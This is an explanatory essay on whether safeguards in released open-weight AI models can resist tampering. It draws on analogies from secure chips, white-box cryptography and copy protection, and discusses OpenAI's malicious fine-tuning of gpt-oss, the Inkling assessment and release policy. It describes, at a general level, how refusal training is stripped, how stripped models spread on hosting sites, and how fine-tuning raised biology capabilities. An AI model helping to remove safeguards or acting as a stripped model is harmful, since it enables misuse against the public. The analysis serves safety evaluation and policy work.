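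Kuhn tested how well a secure chip could resist attack when nobody was guarding it. The chip was a version of the Dallas DS5000 series, which a European security agency had described as the most secure processors on general sale. It encrypted everything it stored externally, and an alarm could make it erase its key. Kuhn left the physical defences alone, sent the chip altered instructions and watched how it reacted until able to make it output the contents of its memory. The attack needed an ordinary computer and about $300 of equipment, and took less than three months to develop in a student laboratory.

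The high price of tools did little to stop attackers either. A machine that could rewire a chip cost several million dollars, but attackers could rent time on one, as they can now rent GPUs. A senior agency official who read a draft of the paper agreed that nobody could keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

Nuclear weapons have far more elaborate protection. Some destroy their own essential parts if a thief tampers with them, and their designers assume that a government that stole a shipment would sacrifice several bombs to get one working. SEAM similarly makes harmful training ruin the model. But bombs are scarce, whereas an attacker who ruins a model loses only the cost of that run and can start again from the original file.

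### Hiding a key inside a program

Many phones have no secure place to store a key, so a payment or streaming app may have to contain the key itself. The phone's owner can pause the app, read its memory and change any instruction. White-box cryptography tries to hide the key from someone with all these powers. The first method, from the early 2000s, builds the key into the cipher, splits the cipher into small operations $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ and replaces each one with a lookup table. Secret scrambling functions $E_i$ disguise what goes into and out of each table:

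$$T_i = E_i \circ g_i \circ E_{i-1}^{-1}.$$

Each table undoes the previous table's scrambling and adds its own. For two tables in a row,

$$T_2 \circ T_1 = E_2 \circ g_2 \circ g_1 \circ E_0^{-1},$$

so the scrambling between them cancels out. The program still computes the right result, but someone who reads its memory sees only scrambled values.

Companies wanted this technology for copy protection and mobile payments, and some built their own versions and relied on keeping the methods secret. The organisers of the WhibOx contest (2019) give this as their reason for starting a public competition in 2017. Designers post programs that contain a hidden key, and attackers try to extract it. Designers don't have to explain their methods, so attackers know less than Kerckhoffs's principle would assume. The results have been poor for designers all the same:

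| Year | Type of program | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | Attackers broke all of them; the winner lasted about four weeks |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | Three survived until the contest closed |
| 2021 | Digital signatures | 97 | Attackers broke all of them within 35 hours |
| 2024 | Digital signatures | 47 | Attackers broke all of them; the strongest lasted almost five days |

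Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) later broke the three winning entries that had survived the 2019 contest. That contest closed 20 days after the submission deadline, and many designers entered just before the deadline, according to the WhibOx contest results, so a late entry had to withstand only about 20 days of attacks. In 2024, a team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and an independent researcher broke 46 programs, according to the WhibOx contest (2024) scoreboard. The rules barred teams from attacking their own entries, so this was apparently every program they were allowed to attack.

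The 2021 contest also shows that attackers may need to know little about a design. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes the methods of the team that broke the most programs. Understanding each disguised program would have taken too long, so the team wrote attacks that ran automatically on all of them. One looked for secret values that a program passed openly to a standard mathematics library, and it broke 32% of the entries. Another exploited numbers that weren't random enough, and it broke 72%. Automated attacks can eliminate weak defences with little effort, but they can't replace a careful study of a strong one.

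These results apply better to some safeguards than to others. A white-box program must contain its key in some form to work, so an attacker always has something to find. A model with refusal training or incomplete unlearning likewise still contains what the safeguard is meant to block, but a model trained on filtered data may not.

Companies can still use white-box programs despite this record. A program that survives for a few weeks may be good enough if the company can send customers a new version with a new key before the old one is broken. The contest also rewards survival time. An unbroken entry's score grows with the square of its age, so an entry that lasts ten days earns 100 times as many points as one that lasts a single day.

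### One break serves everyone

Copy protection has a further problem, because most people who watch an illegal copy of a film did not have to break the protection themselves. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained this with three assumptions: some users will be able to get any widely sold film or program into a form they can copy, people will copy it if it interests them, and fast connections link them to each other. The four engineers worked for Microsoft, which sold copy protection, but they concluded that no copy protection system could keep popular material from leaking.

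They called a system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning a method that defeats one customer's copy also defeats everyone else's. Their standard example was the encryption on DVDs. After programmers worked out how to remove it, the code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such code. A system is stronger if each copy needs a separate attack. For instance, every Dallas chip had its own key, so the secret from one chip did not directly unlock another.

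Open-weight models don't have even this protection, because everyone downloads the same file. Giving each user a different version wouldn't help much, because once one person removes the safeguard and posts the resulting model, anyone can download and use it. If the attacker used LoRA, people who already have the official weights need only download a small file of changes to them.

Sharing also shortens the time a safeguard lasts. Suppose that $n$ groups attack it independently, that each needs an average time $T$ and is equally likely to succeed on any given day, and that a fraction $q$ of them would publish a success. The average wait for a public break is then

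$$\frac{T}{nq}.$$

If 100 groups each need 300 days on average to break a safeguard, and one in ten would publish the attack, the average wait for the first published attack is 30 days. A developer whose own testers needed 300 days could therefore greatly overestimate how long the safeguard will last. But this estimate assumes that the groups succeed independently. If they all lack the same idea, as cryptanalysts did for years with SIKE, adding more groups shortens the wait much less.

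People who remove safeguards from models share the results. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and that many were still available. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the number of models stripped with one recent method rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026. These figures show that a person who wants a model without refusals rarely has to make one, though they depend on how uploaders label their models and don't show how a safeguard built to resist tampering would have fared.

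Some people don't need a computer that can run the model. heise online reported in September 2026 that a start-up was selling access to models stripped of their safeguards, which helps security teams but also creates new opportunities for misuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) notes that criminals increasingly build malicious services on models like these.

### What delay is worth

The 15 minutes in a safe's TL-15 rating are useful because an alarm can bring someone before they run out. The safe does its job if

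$$T_{\text{break}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}},$$

where the three terms are the times needed to open the safe, to notice the attack and to reach the burglar. If the alarm sounds immediately and a guard arrives in ten minutes, 15 minutes of resistance is enough. If nobody will notice until Monday, a burglar who starts on Friday evening can open a safe with a far higher rating.

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to resist well-funded attackers with unsupervised access, and only one of them was deployed. It held earthquake sensors for checking that countries kept to a nuclear test ban. Engineers put the sensors in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole, and filled the hole with concrete. The sensors themselves could detect most attempts to dig them out, and inspectors also made random visits, so someone could respond to tampering.

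Nothing detects an attack on a released model, so $T_{\text{detect}}$ has no upper limit, and nobody could stop the attacker even if someone detected the attack. Sellers of copy protection are better off because they can repair a system after someone breaks it. Satellite TV companies changed their broadcast keys every few seconds to limit the value of a stolen key, and payment companies can keep lists of compromised cards.

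Even these remedies depend on reaching the device. Early pay-TV cards came with every channel enabled, and the company then sent a signal to switch off the channels a subscriber hadn't paid for. Some subscribers put tape over one of the card's electrical contacts so that the signal couldn't change the card, then cancelled their subscriptions. The developer of an open-weight model has no way to send such a signal to copies people have downloaded. A safer new release may draw some users away from the old model, but it doesn't make the old model less dangerous.

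A developer can watch hosting sites for versions of its model with the safeguards removed and ask the sites to take them down. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed one model that its uploader had openly advertised for cyberattacks, although similar ones remained. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. The history of music sharing suggests that such removals have limited but real effects. Biddle and colleagues describe how lawyers easily closed the first central music servers and then crippled Napster, which depended on a central search index. Users moved to decentralised networks, but they lost some convenience, and people who shared large collections faced legal threats.

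Delay can still be valuable if it gives other people time to finish a different defence. Measuring from the day of release, the condition becomes

$$T_{\text{break}} + T_{\text{misuse}} > T_{\text{defence}},$$

where $T_{\text{misuse}}$ is the time an attacker needs to do harm with the stripped model and $T_{\text{defence}}$ is the time until the other defence is ready. Suppose that a model can find flaws in common software and that the software's makers need six weeks to repair them. A safeguard that delays a public break by two months would then prevent many attacks. The same two months would make little difference to a programme for producing vaccines faster if it needed five years.

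### The case for imperfect safeguards

People who defend imperfect safeguards can point to the DVD. Its encryption failed as security, yet Biddle and colleagues write that DVDs "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". Most customers presumably found it easier to buy or rent a film than to look for an illegal copy. A model's safeguard might similarly prevent some harm by stopping people who act on impulse, have little technical skill or give up after the first refusal, even if it doesn't stop every attacker.

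The case is strongest for accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. A company doing such fine-tuning isn't trying to get around the safeguard and has no reason to download a version without it, so it doesn't matter here that one attacker can break the safeguard for everyone. Rosati and colleagues (2026) point out that resistance to accidental misuse can also help a company act responsibly and avoid liability.

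A safeguard can also make the model perform worse once it is removed. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process and often degrades their performance. An attacker may then have to spend more, settle for a less capable model or try several versions before finding a good one. Each of these makes failure more likely if the attacker has a deadline or has to hide the work.

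Other defences can stop some of the misuse that a safeguard misses. If a safeguard stops half of all attempts at misuse and the police or a software update stops half of the rest, only a quarter succeed. A defence can therefore be worth having even if someone can eventually defeat it, as door locks are.

### Replies to that case

The main reply is that a lock protects one door, while a model's safeguard fails for everyone at once. The safeguard works for casual users only until they learn where to find a stripped version. The comparison with DVDs is also weak, because a film studio can make a lot of money even if 5% of viewers have illegal copies, but if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a single user without the safeguard might be too many.

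Defeating a safeguard is also starting to take less skill. Michigan Public reports that removing a model's refusals used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier. Capable AI assistants could also make stronger safeguards easier to attack. When Claude found the attack on HAWK, the person supervising it was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and diagnosing a failed fine-tuning run is probably easier than finding that attack. A closed assistant may refuse to help, but a model whose refusals have been removed would not. Developers can use the same assistants to test their safeguards, but only before release, while attackers can try again with every better assistant that appears afterwards.

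The price of an attack falls too. If an attack costs $C$ today and the price falls by a factor of $g$ each year, an attacker with a budget of $B$ has to wait

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

years to afford it. Suppose that an attack costs $100,000 and the attacker has $10,000. With $g = 1.4$ the wait is almost seven years, but if better training methods and cheaper hardware together raise $g$ to 4, it is only 20 months. No published safeguard is known to make an attack cost anywhere near $100,000, and the fine-tuning runs behind the earlier cost estimates would take less than $50 each.

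Results for large models are also mixed. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed the safety restrictions from one capable open-weight model, it complied with every harmful request in a set of tests. This doesn't prove that the model kept all its abilities. But even if most versions without the restrictions work poorly, users can share the best one.

A safeguard that makes a model less useful can also drive away honest users. Biddle and colleagues argued that copy protection makes a song worth less to customers, so stronger protection may encourage illegal copying. Similarly, if the official model can't do school mathematics or harmless fine-tuning ruins it, a researcher has a reason to choose an unprotected version, which also lacks protection against accidents.

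### When each side is right

How much a safeguard reduces deliberate misuse depends largely on how easily copies without it circulate. Biddle and colleagues considered two extremes: even sophisticated protection is useless if everyone who wants a copy can get one instantly, while even weak protection works very well if people share only within small, isolated groups.

An invented example shows how much a single shared copy of a stripped model, one with its safeguard removed, can reduce the safeguard's benefit. Suppose that 10,000 casual users would each do one unit of harm with an unprotected model and that ten determined attackers would each do 1,000 units, for a total of 20,000. The safeguard stops 90% of the casual users and one of the determined attackers. If nobody shares a stripped model, it prevents $9{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$ units, or half the harm. If someone posts a stripped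 copy, and the determined attacker and 80% of the casual users whom the safeguard had stopped find it, the safeguard prevents only 1,800 units, or 9% of the harm.

The defenders are therefore right about casual misuse as long as good copies with the safeguard removed are hard to find, so hosting sites have some influence over how much a safeguard is worth. They are also right about accidents, if the safeguard leaves the model useful and still allows ordinary fine-tuning. The critics are right about harm that a few determined people could cause, unless another defence will be ready before those people can break the safeguard and use the model.

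Both sides also have to consider what else an attacker could download. If an equally capable model without the safeguard is already available, even a perfect safeguard would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. If the new model is far more capable than any other open-weight model, delaying attackers by a few months could matter a great deal, but the first person to break the safeguard would also give everyone else capabilities they could not get before.

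## Deciding whether to release weights when the safeguard may fail

A developer can also make its decision without trusting the safeguard. It assumes that someone will remove the protection, removes it first, trains the model to be as dangerous as possible and measures what the result can do. If $K(a)$ is the model's dangerous capability after modification $a$, and $T$ is the level at which it would give an attacker serious help, the developer wants to know whether

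$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} K(a) < T,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ again contains every modification within the attacker's reach. A model can meet this condition with no durable safeguard at all, as long as it can't learn enough within the attacker's budget to be dangerous.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would modify it. They instead applied what they called malicious fine-tuning to a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b.

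Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than those in most tests of weight-level safeguards, where a run may cost less than $50.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. In biology, the framework rates a model's capability as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity,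 so the study used o3 for comparison.

The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in each domain, with web browsing for biology and a programming environment for cybersecurity. On four biology tests, the resulting model compared with others as follows:

| Test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
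|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge, multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response, long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to call |
| TroubleshootingBench, diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

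The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After the training, it did better than the human experts on that test, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The statement in the paper's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

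The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find hidden text. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. They did not make the final judgment about risk, but their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

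### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and the results of applying the method to another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight.

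OpenAI changed the study in response to some of the advice. METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA because o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time. How close a model was to High therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models and added training data aimed at the skill the test measures.

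METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations its staff could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this process did not alter its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR checked OpenAI's method but did not attack gpt-oss itself, so its work was not a second-party evaluation of the model.

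METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High biological capability. OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not show them to METR or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how far below High either model was. METR suggested that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation begins.

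### The strength of the developer's attack

The results of malicious fine-tuning depend on the quality of the attack as much as those of a safeguard test do. A clumsy attack makes the safeguard look durable in a safeguard test and the model look harmless in malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI had an advantage over most attackers because it used its best training methods on its own model. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They also did not try long additional training, which could have made up for the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out.

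The biology results show that the attack could work, since one score rose from zero to above the expert level, but there is no such evidence for cybersecurity. The model had not been refusing the cybersecurity challenges, so removing its refusals could not help. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it used its time and tools poorly, which its original training was already meant to improve. They also tried three other ways of raising its scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Their explanation is plausible, but a weak attack would have produced the same small gains. They could have tested the attack on a model known to have more to gain, such as an earlier version of gpt-oss with less training in programming.

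An attacker can also make up for a weak model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone using their own computer to search published code for flaws, but someone breaking into a live system would probably be noticed long before the 367th.

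Even a thorough result goes out of date, because the weights stay the same while methods of training and using them improve. Suppose that the most dangerous version a developer can make scores 45 on some test, that 60 would be dangerous, and that better methods add six points a year. The margin then lasts

$$\frac{60 - 45}{6} = 2.5 \text{ years},$$

and the developer can't withdraw the weights when it runs out. A developer should therefore estimate how fast such methods are improving and set its threshold low enough to leave room for several years of progress.

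The comparison with other models also goes out of date. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Less than a year later, Thinking Machines compared its own model with Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. As stronger open-weight models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could get elsewhere, even if better methods make gpt-oss itself more dangerous.

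### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The lab describes its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. One of the four organisations, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The others examined general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, and behaviour such as deception and sabotage.

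The company mainly considered whether releasing the weights would add materially to the risk already posed by other open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. Inkling was not the most capable open-weight model at the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, it scored 29.7% without tools, compared with 40.1% for GLM 5.2.

Thinking Machines has published less evidence than OpenAI. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the released model scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where higher is safer in this card's scoring. For the worst case, it mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" but gives no results for them. Suppressing refusals shows what a model can already do, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to do more. Without figures or a description of the attack budget, readers can't judge how hard the testers tried. The *Inkling-Small Model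 Card* (2026) describes the same kind of assessment and reaches the same conclusion, again without figures for the altered models.

Both cards do avoid overstating the safeguard. They warn that the models sometimes comply with harmful requests framed as role-play, and advise companies that use the models to add filters instead of relying on refusals alone. This advice helps a company that wants to protect its customers, but an attacker can leave the filters out.

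An assessment of one model also doesn't cover its successor. Thinking Machines released Inkling-2-Small on 12 November 2026 after a lot of additional training in coding, according to Unsloth's *Inkling*. That training could affect the model's cybersecurity skills, so the July results can't show that it is safe to release.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines Lab argues that developers of more capable models should widen access gradually. A company might first offer a model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the company's computers, and give vetted security teams early access. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe enough to release once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find.

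In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse, published smaller versions first and released the largest one that November. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati worked at OpenAI at the time, and that her company's release of Inkling doesn't commit it to publishing the weights of later models.

While the model stays on the company's computers, the company can detect and respond to attacks, but it sees only the people who use the service during that period. Someone who expects the weights to be released in three months can wait and do the harmful work in private. Staged release is therefore better at revealing unexpected uses and giving defenders time than at revealing what a patient attacker intends to do. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the stages have to move quickly, because AI is advancing so fast that what defenders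 learn may soon be out of date.

Some technical arrangements fall between a closed service and an open release. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that part runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also tie a model to secure hardware, or release it in encrypted form and keep sole control over encrypting the inputs. Current methods for encrypted release can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. For now, a monitored service is the most practical first stage for a large model.

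### Which developers publish tampering tests

Few developers publish what their models can do after someone has tampered with them. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most popular 2025 language model from each of the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in the gpt-oss study. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

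Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. They also chose models by popularity, and some of the ten were too weak for a tampering test to reveal much danger. But the ten included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two of the models that OpenAI had used to judge what gpt-oss would add. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way. If the developers of those two models had published worst-case results, OpenAI could have used them in the comparison instead.

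Inkling is a partial exception among later releases, since its developer says it ran such a test but doesn't report the results. The October 2025 count doesn't cover other recent open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved since.

Developers have little reason to volunteer this information. A bad result could delay a release or embarrass the company, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both risks. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without common tests, developers could design superficial safeguards that do well on whatever evaluation they choose.

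### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, includes full-access audits in its advice on open-weight models. An auditor who can only type questions and read answers can't assess what would happen if someone modified the model. With the weights, the auditor can fine-tune the model adversarially and measure its worst-case capabilities, which METR did not do for gpt-oss.

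The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they will release the model. Their evaluations should also draw out as much of a model's capability as the relevant attackers could. These commitments cover both kinds of test, but the code doesn't set an attack budget, so each company still has to define "robust enough" for its own model.

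The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed misuse in a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-1. Its second draft, from January 2025, emphasised marginal risk, the additional risk a model creates compared with what people could already do without it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this idea.

### Judging a model by what it adds

The argument for this standard is that withholding a model prevents harm only if attackers have no good substitute. If a model of equal ability is already on thousands of computers, withholding another will barely inconvenience an attacker, but it will deprive researchers, small companies and security teams of a useful model. The standard also prevents a developer from counting existing dangers against a new model, such as those from instructions that anyone can find with a search engine.

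A developer can also err on the side of caution when comparing its model with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already performed about as well as the released gpt-oss did without browsing. A small lead under these conditions is fairly good evidence that the true lead is small.

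Critics can reply that many small additions make a large one. Suppose that developers agree to release a model only if its dangerous capability is at most $\delta$ points above the best open-weight model available. If the best model starts at $B_0$ and every release uses the full allowance, then after $n$ releases it stands at

$$B_n = B_0 + n\delta.$$

With $B_0 = 40$, $\delta = 3$ and a danger level of 60, seven developers can each follow the rule and the seventh release will still reach 61. The starting point for the next comparison can't fall, because nobody can recall the earlier weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

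Benchmark scores can also understate what a model adds, because they don't measure how many people can run it. Inkling-Small does about as well as Inkling on many general tests, and better on some. But the compressed version of Inkling needs at least four Nvidia B300 chips, while the compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on one, which many more people can afford. If a hypothetical model scored no higher than an older one but gave 5,000 people an ability that only 1,000 had before, 4,000 more people would have that ability. Thinking Machines Lab considered whether its models would make harmful capabilities easier to use, as well as whether they were more capable.

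An estimate of the risk added by releasing a model's weights should compare it only with models that an attacker could obtain and use in the same way. A closed model such as o3 is a useful yardstick for capability, but it doesn't make an equally capable open-weight model harmless, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts. The version of o3 in most of the biology comparisons also had its refusals removed and was not available to the public.

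An absolute limit stops the gradual climb, but once one developer has released a model above it, the others can say that their restraint no longer protects anyone. They will sometimes be right, particularly if the existing model is just as cheap and easy to use. The two standards therefore work best in sequence. While every available model is below the limit, a developer should refuse to be the first to cross it, however small the step. After someone else has crossed it, the comparison with existing models becomes informative again, but the developer has to fine-tune those models as hard as its own and count the new people its release would reach.
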